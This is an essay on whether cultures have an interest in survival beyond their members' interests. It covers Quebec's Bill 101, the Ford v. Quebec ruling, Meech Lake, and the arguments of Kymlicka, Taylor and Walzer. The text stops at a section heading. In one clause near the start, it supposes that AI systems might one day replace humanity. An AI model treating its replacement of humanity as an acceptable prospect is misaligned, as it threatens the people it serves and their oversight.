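# Whether cultures have an interest in survival beyond the interests of their members

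## The question and the Quebec case, 1977 to 1990

A culture is a language together with the institutions and practices that a group passes from one generation to the next. Some cultures end through conquest or the forced schooling of children, and few people doubt that this wrongs somebody. Others end without force. Parents raise their children in a neighboring language because it offers better jobs or because they have married someone who speaks it, and after a few generations nobody speaks the old one. Liberal political philosophers disagree about whether a group may use law to prevent this second kind of ending. By cultural survival they mean that later generations carry on the culture, which is a more ambitious goal than keeping it available to people now alive.

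The debate took its modern shape from Quebec, the one Canadian province with a French-speaking majority. The Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor defended the survival view, that a group may legitimately pursue its culture's survival through indefinite future generations if it respects basic rights. Will Kymlicka, also a Canadian, had developed a member-based view, on which a culture deserves protection only because living individuals need it. Jürgen Habermas and Kwame Anthony Appiah answered Taylor with the freedom objection, that guaranteed survival denies members and their children the freedom to decline the culture. The underlying question is whether a group or culture can have interests or value that do not reduce to what is good for its members. Those who hold the group-interest view think it can. They must then explain which groups qualify, and humanity, which AI systems might one day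 replace, is an obvious candidate.

### Three claims and a test

The sentence "a culture has an interest in survival" can express at least three claims, and people often slide between them.

A culture's "interest" in survival may be shorthand for the interests of the people who live in it. People now alive think, work, pray and bring up children in a culture, and they would suffer if it collapsed. An old man who speaks only the local language, for example, needs a doctor who speaks it too.

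The claim that a culture has an interest in survival may instead describe an aim its members share. People often want things to happen after they die, which is why they plant oaks, endow libraries and write wills. Members of a group can together want their great-grandchildren to speak the group's language, even if each member is certain to live out a comfortable life in it. The interest still belongs to living people, though it concerns how people who do not yet exist will act.

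The sentence may instead be meant literally, as a claim that the culture has an interest of its own. On this reading, events can be good or bad for the culture, or for the group as a continuing body, much as they can for a person, and its end would be bad for it whatever its members wanted.

A thought experiment helps to tell the claims apart. Suppose a group has a thousand members left, and all of them come to prefer a neighboring culture. Nobody has threatened or shamed them, and good jobs and schools are open to them in their own language. They gladly adopt the new culture, and soon nobody practices the old one. Does this wrong anyone or anything?

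Someone who cares only about the members' need will answer no, since each of the thousand has a culture to live in and it is the one they prefer. The answer is less settled for someone who cares about the members' shared aim. None of the thousand still holds that aim, so the change frustrates no one living, but their great-grandparents may have held it and made sacrifices for it. Someone who thinks the dead have claims on the living can say that the thousand have let their ancestors down, as heirs do when they sell a collection they promised to keep together, while someone who thinks such claims lapse at death will find no wrong. Only the claim that the culture has an interest of its own implies that the change harms something even if no person, living or dead, has a complaint. Even then, the harm might not be a wrong, since a shopkeeper harms a rival by selling better bread and the thousand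 might likewise be within their rights.

Many people who consider the case feel regret but cannot name a victim. Their regret is weak evidence that the culture has an interest of its own, because it may be a response to impersonal value, the value something has whether or not it is good for anyone. A person can think the world is worse for losing a language without thinking that the language had anything at stake, just as they can with a painting.

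The test assumes that all thousand members can make the change and that they do so freely. If one woman cannot, her need returns and the others may owe her something. If employers or officials pushed the group into it, the members have suffered an ordinary injustice, which can be condemned without a theory of cultures. Actual cases nearly always involve pressure, so a person's indignation about them seldom shows which of the claims they hold. In a variation closer to political life, the parents keep the culture and want it to last, while their grown children freely drop it. The parents still have neighbors, newspapers and churches in their own language, so their need is met, but their aim fails. The question is whether they have a complaint, and against whom. Quebec faced a version of that question in the 1960s, with a good deal of economic pressure as well.

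### La survivance and the arithmetic of transmission

Britain took New France from the French crown in 1763. After that, the great majority of immigrants to Canada came from English-speaking regions, and English-speakers eventually became the majority. French Canadians called their aim of surviving as a French-speaking people in North America la survivance. Because few immigrants came from France, this aim depended on births. French Canadians hoped that large families would make up for military defeat, a hope known at the time as la revanche des berceaux ("the revenge of the cradles").

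That hope faded in the 1960s. During the Quiet Revolution, when Quebec rapidly secularized and built a modern state, the birth rate fell abruptly. Immigrants meanwhile tended to adopt English and send their children to English schools. English-speakers had briefly outnumbered French-speakers in Montreal in the mid-nineteenth century, and, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Bill 101* (2019), some demographers now expected them to do so again. The worry was about the long-term trend, as French was in no danger of vanishing from the province within a lifetime. At the 1981 census, about 82 percent of Quebec's people still had it as their mother tongue, against less than 6 percent in neighboring Ontario.

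Arithmetic shows why births and the schooling of immigrants mattered so much. Suppose a group has N members, each generation has f children per member, and a share t of those children take up the group's language. After g generations the group has N(ft)^g members, so its size holds steady only if ft equals 1. When families are large, the group can lose some of its children and still grow. If f is 1.5, for example, it grows as long as more than two-thirds of the children take up the language. If f is below 1, the group shrinks even if every child takes up the language.

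Suppose a group has a million speakers, with f = 0.8 and t = 0.9. These figures are invented and do not describe Quebec. Then ft is 0.72, so the group loses 28% of its members each generation, and about 269,000 remain after four generations. With perfect transmission (t = 1), about 410,000 would remain.

Recruits from outside change the result. Suppose that in each generation 350,000 children grow up in new immigrant families and a share s of them take up the group's language. The group gains R = 350,000 × s members per generation, whose descendants have children and pass on the language at the same rates as everyone else. Each generation is ft times the size of the previous one, plus R, so the group's size approaches R/(1 − ft). If 40 percent of the newcomers' children join, R is 140,000 and the group shrinks toward half a million, but if 80 percent join, R is 280,000, which exactly replaces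 the loss.

| Generation | No recruits | 40 percent of newcomers' children join | 80 percent join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 720,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 518,400 | 759,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 373,248 | 686,624 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 268,739 | 634,369 | 1,000,000 |

The model is crude. It counts a bilingual child as either in or out, and it holds f, t and s fixed when in practice they change with wages, prestige and law. Still, it shows that a government can serve every living speaker well, with French hospitals and French courts, while the number of speakers falls. Talk of "protecting" a culture tends to hide this. The outcome depends on whether children and newcomers, who do not yet share the aim of keeping the language alive, take it up. Taylor later built his case on this feature of survival policies, which, he wrote in *The Politics of Recognition*,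 "actively seek to create members of the community."

### The Charter of the French Language

Quebec made its first attempt at a comprehensive language law in 1974 with the Official Language Act. The act's preamble, which the University of Ottawa reproduces, described French as a national heritage that "the body politic is in duty bound to preserve." That wording does not make clear to whom Quebec owed the duty. The act allowed some teaching in English and let the education minister require children seeking it to take an aptitude test.

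In 1976 the Parti Québécois, which sought independence for Quebec, won a provincial election. The following August its government replaced the existing language act with a much stronger law, the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Charte de la langue française* (1977), known as Bill 101. Denise Daoust wrote in *La planification linguistique au Québec* that the law's objective was to make Quebec an essentially francophone society.

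The legislators gave several grounds for the law in the 1977 preamble, which does not contain the word "survival". These grounds do not all support the same claim about whose interest was at stake. The legislators wrote that French lets the Québécois people express its identity. They appealed to the will of Quebecers to secure the quality and influence of the language, which is close to a statement of shared aim. They also acknowledged the right of First Nations and Inuit in Quebec to maintain and develop their own languages and cultures. Finally, they placed the law within a worldwide movement to revalue national cultures, which in their view obliges each people to make its own contribution to the international community. On this last ground, the culture matters to outsiders as well as to its members.

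The law's schooling rules bear most directly on the arithmetic. The law made French the language of kindergartens and of primary and secondary schools, including private schools that took public subsidies. Parents could request an English education for their child if one of them had attended English primary school in Quebec. They could also request it if, when the law came into force, one of them lived in Quebec and had attended English primary school elsewhere, or the child was already lawfully in an English school in Quebec. Eligibility therefore depended on a parent's own schooling, whatever language the family spoke at home. An Italian or Greek family arriving in Montreal in 1978 had to use the French schools. So did an English-speaking family moving from Toronto that year, and so did most French-speaking families who had been in Quebec for three centuries. In the model, the rules affected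 s, the share of newcomers' children who take up French, and t, the share of francophones' own children who keep it.

The rules on work were aimed at adults. Employers had to address their staff and publish job offers in French. They could not dismiss or demote a worker for speaking only French, and if they required another language for a post, they had to prove that the job needed it. Larger firms came under a "francization" program, which Taylor summarizes as requiring businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. Product labels, menus and wine lists also had to be in French, and any translation could be no more prominent than the French text. A shop could sell a game that required English vocabulary only if a French version was on the market on terms at least as favorable.

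Article 58, which became the most famous provision, required public signs and commercial advertising to be in French only, and article 69 did the same for firm names. The exceptions were narrow. Businesses of up to four people, counting the owner, could add another language on their premises if the French was at least as visible, and shops specializing in the goods of a foreign nation or an ethnic group could add that nation's or group's language. Nonprofit religious, political and humanitarian messages were exempt.

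Much of this fits the member-based view. A mechanic who loses his job because he speaks no English is a living person with an ordinary grievance, and so is a customer who cannot read a warranty. The work rules also gave families a reason to keep or learn French without compelling any child. The schooling rules are harder to fit. The newly arrived Greek child has no French culture to lose, and the francophone parents who want an English education for their daughter are asking for less of the culture. Defenders can say that French schools benefit the immigrant child by opening the majority's jobs and public life to her. That would justify teaching her French well, but it does less to explain why the law barred the francophone daughter from an English school, which requires an appeal to the shared aim.

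The law had solid public support, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Bill 101 (1977)*. Its opponents included English-speakers and "allophones," the Quebec term for people whose first language is neither French nor English. A historical account quoted in Global News' *Fact file what is Bill 101* adds some francophone parents, who were angry at losing the right to enroll their children in English schools. These parents matter to the philosophical dispute out of proportion to their numbers, because they belonged to the group whose survival the law was meant to secure.

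### The notwithstanding clause and Ford v. Quebec

In 1982 Canada adopted the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which allows courts to strike down federal and provincial laws that violate listed rights. Section 1 permits reasonable limits on those rights if a government can justify them in a free and democratic society. Section 33, the notwithstanding clause, allows a legislature to declare that a law operates despite certain rights, including freedom of expression and equality. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Quebec's government had not consented to the new constitution, and in June 1982 the province's legislature re-enacted all of its earlier statutes with a standard notwithstanding declaration attached.

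The declaration could not protect the school rules as enacted, because the notwithstanding clause does not apply to section 23 of the Canadian Charter. That section gives certain parents a right to have their children taught in the official language of a provincial minority. In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Bill 101 denied this right outright in Quebec. The ruling opened Quebec's English schools to certain children who had studied in English elsewhere in Canada, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bill 101 (Plain-Language Summary)* explains, but it did not help newcomers from abroad.

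The sign rules reached the same court in a case that a group of businesses had begun in February 1984. The claimants included a shoe company, a dry cleaner, a cheese company and Valerie Ford. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case, *Ford c. Québec (Procureur général)*, known in English as Ford v. Quebec, in December 1988. It first had to determine which charter applied to each rule. The notwithstanding declaration covering article 69, the rule on firm names, had expired in 1987, so the Canadian Charter applied to that article. A newer declaration still shielded article 58, the rule on signs. But Quebec's own Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms also guarantees free expression, and nothing shielded article 58 from it. The judges could therefore strike down the sign rule under a Quebec statute.

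The judges held that freedom of expression includes the freedom to choose one's language, because language colors the content and meaning of what a person says and lets both peoples and individuals express their identity. They held that commercial speech has the same protection. They then considered whether Quebec could justify the limit, and they agreed with the province about the law's purpose. They accepted that French was vulnerable in Quebec and that ensuring its survival was a real and pressing need. They attributed the threat partly to the assimilation of francophones outside Quebec, the attraction of English for immigrants, and the dominance of English at the higher levels of the economy. Before 1977, Quebec's visage linguistique, the mix of languages visible on its streets, had often suggested that English mattered as much as French. Young francophones could conclude that the language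 of success was English, and immigrants could conclude that it would be wiser to join the English-speaking community.

The province failed on proportionality, the requirement that a limit go no further than its purpose needs. Its attorney general had not really tried to show that French had to appear alone, and relied instead on the general democratic legitimacy of the language policy. In the English text of the judgment, reproduced in the Department of Justice Canada's *Annotated Language Laws of Canada* (2017), the Supreme Court said Quebec could require French on every sign, and even its "marked predominance" over other languages, but could not require French exclusively. The court also found discrimination, because a rule that formally applied to everyone let francophone shopkeepers use their usual language and forbade others to use theirs.

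The judgment establishes less about cultural interests than its wording might suggest. The judges treated the survival of French as a purpose weighty enough to limit individual rights, which is an important point in Quebec's favour. But the claimants had conceded the importance of that purpose, so no one argued in court about whose interest it served. The judges' reasoning works equally well whether survival matters to living francophones who fear losing their position or is something francophones jointly want for their descendants, and it never relies on an interest belonging to the language or the culture itself.

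Quebec's government responded to the ruling by invoking the notwithstanding clause. Bill 178, passed in 1988, kept outdoor signs in French only but allowed other languages inside shops. The Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages, in *The Supreme Court of Canada declares void Quebec's provisions on French-only signage*, records the discontent that followed among English-speakers in Quebec and across Canada. When the override expired in 1993, the province required French to be predominant, as the judges had said it could.

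### Meech Lake

The dispute over signs broke out during a larger constitutional negotiation. In 1987 the prime minister and the ten provincial premiers had agreed at Meech Lake, near Ottawa, on constitutional amendments meant to win Quebec's consent to the settlement of 1982. One clause recognized Quebec as a "distinct society" and directed courts to interpret the rest of the constitution, including the Canadian Charter, in that light. Taylor describes this as making it possible for the same right to apply somewhat differently in different provinces. For example, courts could uphold a limit on English signs in Quebec but strike down a comparable limit on another language in Alberta.

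Many Canadians outside Quebec found this unacceptable and demanded that the Charter take precedence over the new clause. Taylor grants that old prejudice against Quebec played some part in their opposition, but he also finds two serious objections in it. The first is that collective goals may require a government to restrict individual rights, as the language laws already did. The second is that a government that adopts the goals of one national group may wrong other citizens, even if it infringes no other right of theirs, because it treats them as outsiders to the common project. Both objections owe much to procedural liberalism, the doctrine that the state should treat citizens fairly and take no side on what makes a life good. Many Quebecers saw the demand as an attempt to take back what the clause gave them. If the Charter prevailed whenever the two conflicted, the clause would lose much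 of its force as a guide to interpretation.

The amendments needed approval from Parliament and all ten provincial legislatures within three years. They still lacked approval from Manitoba and Newfoundland when the deadline passed on June 23, 1990. Quebec kept its language laws and its access to the notwithstanding clause, but the constitution did not recognize the aim of those laws.

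## Protecting culture for present members and for future generations, 1989 to 1992

Will Kymlicka published *Liberalism, Community and Culture* in 1989, while Canada's provinces were still debating the Meech Lake amendments. He argued that liberals who care only about individuals already have a reason to protect minority cultures. His main case was Canada's aboriginal peoples, some of whom restricted outsiders' rights to live, vote or buy land in their territory. Many liberals regarded such restrictions as ethnic privilege. Kymlicka wanted to defend the restrictions without having the state decide which ways of life are best, and without treating the group as if it mattered apart from its members.

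### Culture as a context of choice

Kymlicka begins by arguing that freedom requires options. People want to lead lives that are in fact good, but they can be wrong about which lives those are. A man may give twenty years to a career and then decide that it was never worth the trouble. He needs the liberty to live by his current beliefs and also to question them and change course. Neither liberty is of much use to him without other ways of life to choose from.

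Culture gives people options for how to live and helps them understand those options. A girl in a Cree village who wonders whether to become a hunter, a nurse or a band councillor knows these roles because people around her fill them, talk about them and tell stories of those who filled them well or badly. This is how she learns what each role demands and why anyone would want it. Taylor, summarizing the argument, says that a person needs an undamaged "cultural language" in which to define and pursue her own idea of a good life.

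Kymlicka adds that people cannot easily exchange one culture for another. An adult who moves into a new language can learn its grammar in a few years but may never learn to tell a joke in it or read the mood of a meeting. Members of a failing culture may therefore lose the options they understand before they gain any others. Kymlicka concludes that secure membership in one's culture is a primary good, John Rawls's term for the things people need whatever else they want. The political theorist Amy Gutmann reasons the same way in her introduction to *Multiculturalism* by Taylor, Appiah and colleagues (1994). If most people need a secure cultural context to give their choices meaning, she argues, liberal states must help disadvantaged groups preserve theirs against the majority's culture.

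Kymlicka argued from fairness that a minority may be owed something extra. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of circumstances they did not choose. He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, each with the same money to bid. In Kymlicka's version, the survivors come from two ships, one much larger than the other, and discover only after the auction that the two sets of passengers belong to different nationalities. Everyone has an equal share of resources, but the members of the smaller group are scattered among the larger one and must spend part of their share on coming together before they can live and work in their own language. The larger group can already do so without spending anything. Since nobody chose which group to be born into, the minority seems to have a claim under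 Dworkin's principle to compensation, through extra resources or special rights.

Few people would deny the premise that freedom requires options, but a person might draw her options from several cultures at once. A teenager in Montreal who speaks Italian to her grandmother, French at school and English with her friends has plenty to choose from, though no single culture supplied it all. Kymlicka has to rely on the difficulty of switching cultures to show that a Cree hunter of fifty needs Cree options in particular, and that difficulty depends heavily on age. Switching is hard at fifty and easier at fifteen. A newborn faces no such difficulty, since she will learn whatever language people speak to her.

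The member-based view can still justify protecting a language for some time into the future. A French-speaking girl who was five in 1989 may live until 2070. Throughout her life she will need doctors, workmates and neighbors who speak her language, including many who are not yet born. If she brings up her own children in French, they will have the same claim. Protection can therefore continue from one generation to the next without any appeal to the interests of the distant future. But this depends on parents wanting to pass the language on. If they raise their children in English, the children will need English, and Kymlicka's argument gives the state no reason to object except the needs of French-speakers who are still alive. In a large group those needs may be easy to meet. In the earlier invented example of a million speakers who recruit nobody, about 370,000 remain after three generations,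 which is enough to staff hospitals and support a newspaper.

### A culture's existence and its character

Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a given time, to keep a policy of protecting culture from favoring whatever the group's leaders or older members regard as proper. *Charles Taylor et l'abandon de la survivance* (Chénier 2003) describes this as a distinction between structure and character. The structure provides people with meaningful options, and members can change many features of their culture while the structure stays in place.

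Kymlicka's example is Quebec during the Quiet Revolution, when the Catholic Church lost much of its hold on schools and hospitals. The character of French Quebecers' culture changed, but the culture survived because they still formed a society with its own language and institutions.

The distinction limits what a government may do. It may stop English from displacing French at work if francophones would otherwise lose their context of choice, but it may not use the law to keep Quebec Catholic. The culture is protected for the sake of its members' options, and such a law would reduce them. The distinction is easier to apply to Quebec, because a language can outlast almost any change in its speakers' beliefs, than to a people held together by a religion or a livelihood. If everyone in a Cree village gives up hunting, it is not obvious whether they have changed their culture or ended it.

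In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka kept the basic argument but specified more closely which cultures it covers. It applies to what he called societal cultures, which have institutions spanning the whole of ordinary life, from schools and workplaces to media and government, and usually a shared language and territory. French Quebec has a societal culture, but the Italian community of Toronto does not, however attached its members may be to their community. Kymlicka distinguished national minorities, which had complete societies of their own before a larger state absorbed them, from immigrant groups. National minorities, he argued, may claim powers of self-government. Immigrants may claim exemptions and support that let them join the majority's institutions on fair terms, but people who chose to emigrate have given up the claim to rebuild their old society in the new country.

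He also dealt more directly with the fact that some people gladly change cultures. He compared leaving one's culture to taking a vow of poverty, which people are free to do but nobody may expect of them. The premise is then about what others can fairly ask of a person, whereas the 1989 argument relied on how hard it is to switch cultures. The new premise suits Quebec better, since many bilingual Montrealers could live in English.

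Kymlicka also added a distinction between external protections, which shield a minority from the decisions of the larger society, and internal restrictions, which limit the basic liberties of the minority's own members. He accepted many of the former and rejected the latter. Bill 101's rules on work look like an external protection. Its rule keeping most francophone children out of English schools limits the group's own members, so whether it counts as an internal restriction depends on whether parents have a basic liberty to choose the language of a publicly funded education. Kymlicka also pointed out that a state can do without an official church but must run its courts and schools in some language, and therefore always favors somebody's culture. That concession brings him closer to Taylor, though they still disagree about protecting culture for future generations.

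### Taylor's case for survival

Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition*, based on a lecture at Princeton University, approaches the language laws through the history of ideas about respect. Modern citizens expect equal dignity, which means the same rights for everyone. They have also absorbed the idea that each person has an original way of being human and should be true to it. Taylor associates this idea with the eighteenth-century German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who applied it to peoples as well. Taylor adds that people work out their identities in conversation, and sometimes in conflict, with others, whose contempt can therefore do them real harm.

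These ideas lead people to ask the state to acknowledge what is distinctive about them. Some of the measures they ask for are temporary, such as preferential hiring, which its defenders often say will put groups on an equal footing and then be replaced by rules that ignore group differences. Other measures are meant to preserve a group's distinctness "not just now but forever." Taylor asks what could be more legitimate than a person's wish that her identity never be lost.

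In a long footnote, Taylor grants that Kymlicka's reasoning is valid "(perhaps)" for existing people who find themselves in a culture under pressure and can flourish in it or not at all. But it does not justify measures to ensure the culture's survival through indefinite future generations, which, he writes, is what French Canadians and Indian bands are asking for. Taylor identifies a real mismatch between the theory and the demand, but he does not settle which should give way. Kymlicka could accept this and answer that justice entitles these groups to a good deal, though less than they want. Taylor therefore needs a separate argument that the larger demand is legitimate.

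Taylor first considers whether procedural liberals could accommodate the goal of cultural survival on their own terms. They might treat French as a collective resource, like clean air or green spaces, and preserve it for whoever wishes to use it. Taylor thinks this describes some of the federal government's bilingualism measures, but not the full purpose of survival policies. People a century from now will want clean air whatever anyone does today, but they will want French only if somebody brings them up in it or gives them a reason to learn it. A government that aims at survival must therefore ensure that future people want the culture it preserves. Taylor openly accepts this, saying that such policies seek to create members of the community and cannot be understood as a service to people who already exist.

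Taylor's positive case starts from the members' aspiration to survive as a people, which no member can achieve alone. He argues that public policy can properly pursue a good that has to be sought in common, and that a state that refuses to do so in the name of neutrality imposes on Quebecers a model of liberal society they do not share. He holds that a society can instead organize itself around a definition of the good life without belittling those who reject that definition, provided it respects diversity and safeguards fundamental rights.

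The claim that the good must be sought in common doesn't explain why a law is needed, since people often pursue shared aims, such as maintaining an orchestra, without one. A simplified example shows why language may be different. Each of a million francophone families would gain 1 unit from sending a child to an English school, because of better job prospects, and each values the survival of French at 100 units. One child's schooling changes the chance that French survives by one in a million. A family that chooses the English school therefore gains 1 unit and loses an expected 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.0001. Every family has the same reason to choose it, but if all of them do, French disappears and each family ends up 99 units worse off. A law closing the English schools to all of them would preserve French, which every family values more than the better job prospects.

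This argument relies only on the members' shared aim, and a procedural liberal could accept much of it. But it works only for families who hold that aim. A francophone family that places no value on survival loses 1 unit under the law, and so does a Greek family that arrived last year. To justify binding these families, Taylor has to rely on the stronger claim that a society may adopt a goal some of its citizens reject. He says he endorses this kind of liberalism but cannot argue for it in the essay.

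Taylor would guarantee dissenters their fundamental liberties, which he distinguishes from privileges and immunities. The fundamental liberties include life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion, and he holds that no government may infringe them. Privileges and immunities are important, but a government may restrict them if it has strong reasons of public policy. Taylor counts having commercial signs in the language of one's choice as a privilege, and he thinks people who call this a fundamental right overlook an essential boundary.

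Taylor identifies the fundamental liberties by their long standing in the liberal tradition and gives no test for new cases. The Supreme Court of Canada had considered the same example in Ford and held that freedom of expression includes the choice of language, even on a shop sign. Few people would say that a shoe shop's sign matters as much as a political pamphlet. But a ban on English pamphlets would also serve the survival of French, and Taylor would presumably condemn it, so the importance of the goal cannot distinguish the permitted restrictions from the forbidden ones. The philosopher Pierre-Yves Bonin, one of the critics Chénier discusses, objects that Taylor's model does not set clear enough limits on state intervention. The schooling rules show the difficulty best, because they do more for the survival of French than the sign rules and affect families more deeply, yet Taylor's list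 of fundamental liberties does not mention schooling.

Taylor's case for survival does not depend on the merit of the culture. He treats the demand that everyone recognize the equal worth of different cultures as a further and more doubtful one. He thinks people should presume that any culture that has animated a whole society over a considerable time contains something important for all human beings. But nobody can demand a favorable judgment as a right, because studying the culture might not confirm the presumption. Quebecers therefore do not have to show that their novels are as good as Ontario's before they may pass language laws to keep French alive.

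### Walzer's two liberalisms

The American political theorist Michael Walzer, commenting on the essay in Taylor and colleagues' volume, gave the two positions the names that later writers adopted. Under "Liberalism 1" the state defends individual rights as strongly as possible and stays rigorously neutral, with no cultural or religious projects and no collective goals beyond the freedom, welfare and safety of its citizens. Under "Liberalism 2" a state may help one or a few nations, cultures or religions survive and flourish, as long as it protects the basic rights of citizens who do not share that commitment.

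Walzer agreed with Taylor but noticed that Liberalism 2 is permissive. Taylor had written that liberals of his kind will weigh uniform treatment against cultural survival and "opt sometimes in favor of the latter." They will therefore sometimes opt for uniform treatment, so Liberalism 2 allows a state to adopt Liberalism 1. Taylor himself pictured something like this for Canada, with Quebec pursuing the survival of French while the federal government stayed neutral among the country's ethnic and religious groups.

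Walzer thinks that whether a state should choose neutrality depends on history. Norway, France and the Netherlands resemble Quebec more than they resemble Canada. Their governments openly support the majority's language, literature and calendar, and they count as liberal because they leave minorities free to organize and to bring up children in their own ways. Walzer does not think Norway owes its minorities the same support it gives its majority. To provide it, the state would have to separate the minorities and give each a public space like Quebec's, where none now exists.

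The United States is a different kind of society, "a nation of nationalities," as Walzer calls it, using Horace Kallen's phrase. If its government took responsibility for the survival of every group, it would probably have to give groups control of public money, run partly segregated schools, and set job quotas that encouraged people to register with one group or another. This would curtail individual rights far more than anything Norway or Quebec requires. Walzer also thinks immigrants have already made the choice, because they came prepared to take cultural risks and leave the certainties of their old way of life behind. For these reasons he chooses Liberalism 1 for the United States, but he does not recommend it everywhere. He admits that American neutrality is often hypocritical and never complete, and that some groups run greater risks than others.

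The argument from immigrants' choice covers fewer people than Walzer's conclusion does. It does not apply to Native Americans, the descendants of enslaved Africans, or immigrants' grandchildren, none of whom chose to immigrate. For these groups, his conclusion has to rest on the practical argument about segregation and quotas. An Italian who moves to Chicago can give up her own claim to live among Italian-speakers. If Italian culture had its own claim to continue in Chicago, she could not give that up on its behalf. By treating the immigrants' decision as relevant, Walzer therefore assumes that claims to cultural survival belong to a culture's members.

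### Irreducibly social goods

Taylor's earlier paper, "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), seems to point in the other direction. In it he attacks the assumption that all goods are ultimately the goods of individuals. Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, set out Taylor's account of the utilitarian reasoning behind that assumption. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, which they measure in satisfaction. Since only individuals feel satisfaction, they conclude that every good must be good for some individual.

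Taylor agrees that many public benefits fit this account. A dam helps everyone who lives beside the river, and national defense helps every citizen, but each is good only because it benefits individuals. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, offers a test for distinguishing such goods from irreducibly social ones. Suppose four friends rent a car for a holiday. One can say that the car is good for each of them, or that it is good for the group. The good would be irreducibly social if the second statement added something to the first, but here it surely doesn't, so the good reduces to individual goods.

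Taylor turns to meaning to find such goods. He contrasts plain events, which can happen against any background, with events that depend on a shared background of meaning. A man can wave his hand on a desert island, but the wave can be a greeting only where people understand it as one. Similarly, Taylor says, nothing a Neolithic farmer in Upper Syria said could have counted as calling a woman sophisticated, because the farmers' language had no place for the description. This differs from their inability to build a pyramid, for which they were too poor or too few. Taylor draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to argue that a language is the practice of a community. Individual speakers use it and gradually alter it, but none of them owns a portion of it.

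Taylor then moves from meaning to value. Many of the things people prize, such as a style of music or a form of courtesy, are possible only within a particular culture. Nobody can describe flamenco apart from the traditions of song and dance that make it what it is, or get it any other way. Those traditions are therefore not a means to flamenco in the way a dam is a means to dry fields, since an engineer can describe dry fields without mentioning dams and could look for another way to get them. Rothfork's teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, report Taylor's conclusion that if such experiences are worth cultivating, the cultures that make them possible are worth fostering for themselves and not as contingent instruments.

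Taylor also describes another kind of irreducibly social good, which people value as something they share. His usual example is friendship, and he makes a similar point about citizens who govern themselves together. Part of what each friend values is that the friendship is shared, whereas two farmers merely each benefit from the same dam.

None of these arguments shows that a culture has interests. If a culture is worth fostering for itself, it has the kind of value a painting may have. That may give people a reason to keep the culture going, but it does not give the culture a stake in whether it survives. The argument from friendship also does not establish a group interest, because only the two friends enjoy the friendship, even though neither could enjoy it alone.

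Vuille is more skeptical, concluding that neither Taylor's cultural goods nor his shared goods satisfy the definition of an irreducibly social good, and that no example does. He proposes a more modest idea, that some things, such as love, parties and sporting contests, can be good for one person only if they are also good for others. A guest cannot have much fun at a party where everyone else is bored. This idea keeps much of what Taylor noticed, and it fits a language fairly well, since French is of little use to a lone speaker. But the value still lies in what people get from one another, and Vuille acknowledges that his definition loses the political implications Taylor wanted.

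Helfer and Camati argue that if some goods are irreducibly social, only a cultural community as such can enjoy them, and the community therefore needs collective rights to safeguard its basic structure. This inference is too quick. Two singers cannot perform a duet separately, but it does not follow that a third party, the pair, enjoys the singing. Similarly, individuals might need rights that they can exercise only together, even if the group has no enjoyment or interest of its own.

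Taylor warned against drawing political conclusions directly from claims about what society is. In another essay he separated ontological questions, about whether one can explain social life and its goods entirely in terms of individuals, from questions of advocacy, about how much weight individual rights should have against collective goals. A person can believe that goods such as language are irreducibly social and still favour the widest individual freedom. In *Arguing from Identity*, Sadian (2009) uses this distinction against Taylor's own politics. He finds Taylor's account of identity persuasive on several points but concludes that it does not by itself justify state support for particular ways of life in decline. The criticism seems right. If French is a good that nobody can hold alone, that explains why individual rights to speak it may not be enough to keep it alive, but Quebecers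 still have to decide how much freedom to give up for it.

Some phrases in *The Politics of Recognition* could be read literally as treating cultures as agents. Taylor writes that "we let cultures defend themselves, within reasonable bounds," and speaks of a potential to define one's own identity "as an individual, and also as a culture." But when he explains what is at stake in Quebec, he refers to a desire of peoples, to what "members of distinct societies really aspire to," and to Quebecers' collective goal. He objects that Meech Lake's opponents frustrated this aspiration. The essay is most coherent if the "cultures" that defend themselves are the people who share a culture. On that reading, Taylor ascribes a shared aim to the members and gives the culture a value that does not depend on its usefulness, without needing to say that the culture has an interest.

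In the case of the thousand members who all gladly adopt a neighboring culture, Taylor's political argument does not apply, because nobody still holds the aim it defends. But his paper on social goods would allow him to say that something worth fostering has been lost, along with experiences that only it made possible. That is a reason for regret, and perhaps for having tried to interest the thousand in staying. Still, it would be odd to coerce the last thousand speakers of a language for a good that none of them still wants.

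### French as a common public language

Taylor may later have stopped relying on survival altogether. Chénier bases this reading on Taylor's June 1999 article in the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir*, "De la nation culturelle à la nation politique" ("From the cultural nation to the political nation"). In it, Taylor names three essential elements of Quebec's political identity: a political ethic of human rights, equality and democracy; French as the public language; and a certain relation to the province's history. He adds that all three must remain open to challenge. A society that renews itself partly through immigration should expect to redefine its basic points of reference repeatedly, and newcomers should have a say in the result.

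Chénier thinks this changes the justification for the language laws. In 1991 Taylor had said that Quebec was not neutral between people who valued loyalty to the culture of their ancestors and people who wanted to break away from it. In 1999 he dropped the appeal to ancestors and made a democratic argument that people who decide their future together must deliberate together, and so need a common language. Chénier also sees a return to Taylor's writing of the 1980s, which had treated citizens' participation in politics as the mark of a healthy liberal society. The change addresses critics' point that immigrants could hardly share the aim of French Canadian survival. It also brings Taylor close to Kymlicka, since a public language serves citizens who are alive now. The Montreal philosopher Dominique Leydet had already argued that even a neutral liberal could support French on this ground.

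Chénier's reading is plausible, but it rests mainly on one newspaper article, and he writes only that Taylor "seems" to have changed his mind. Taylor did not say that the wish to survive as a people was illegitimate. The democratic argument shows that Quebecers need a common language, but English would do as well if everyone spoke it. The appeal to survival had explained why that language should be French. Chénier worries that the democratic argument makes French a mere political instrument, which would be a strange result for a philosopher who had spent years criticizing instrumental thinking. Taylor can reply that most Quebecers already speak French, which is a good reason now but would weaken if the majority began to drift toward English. He would then have to appeal to Quebec's history, and to the wish of those who value that history that it should continue in French.

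## The objection from members' freedom, 1991 to 1994

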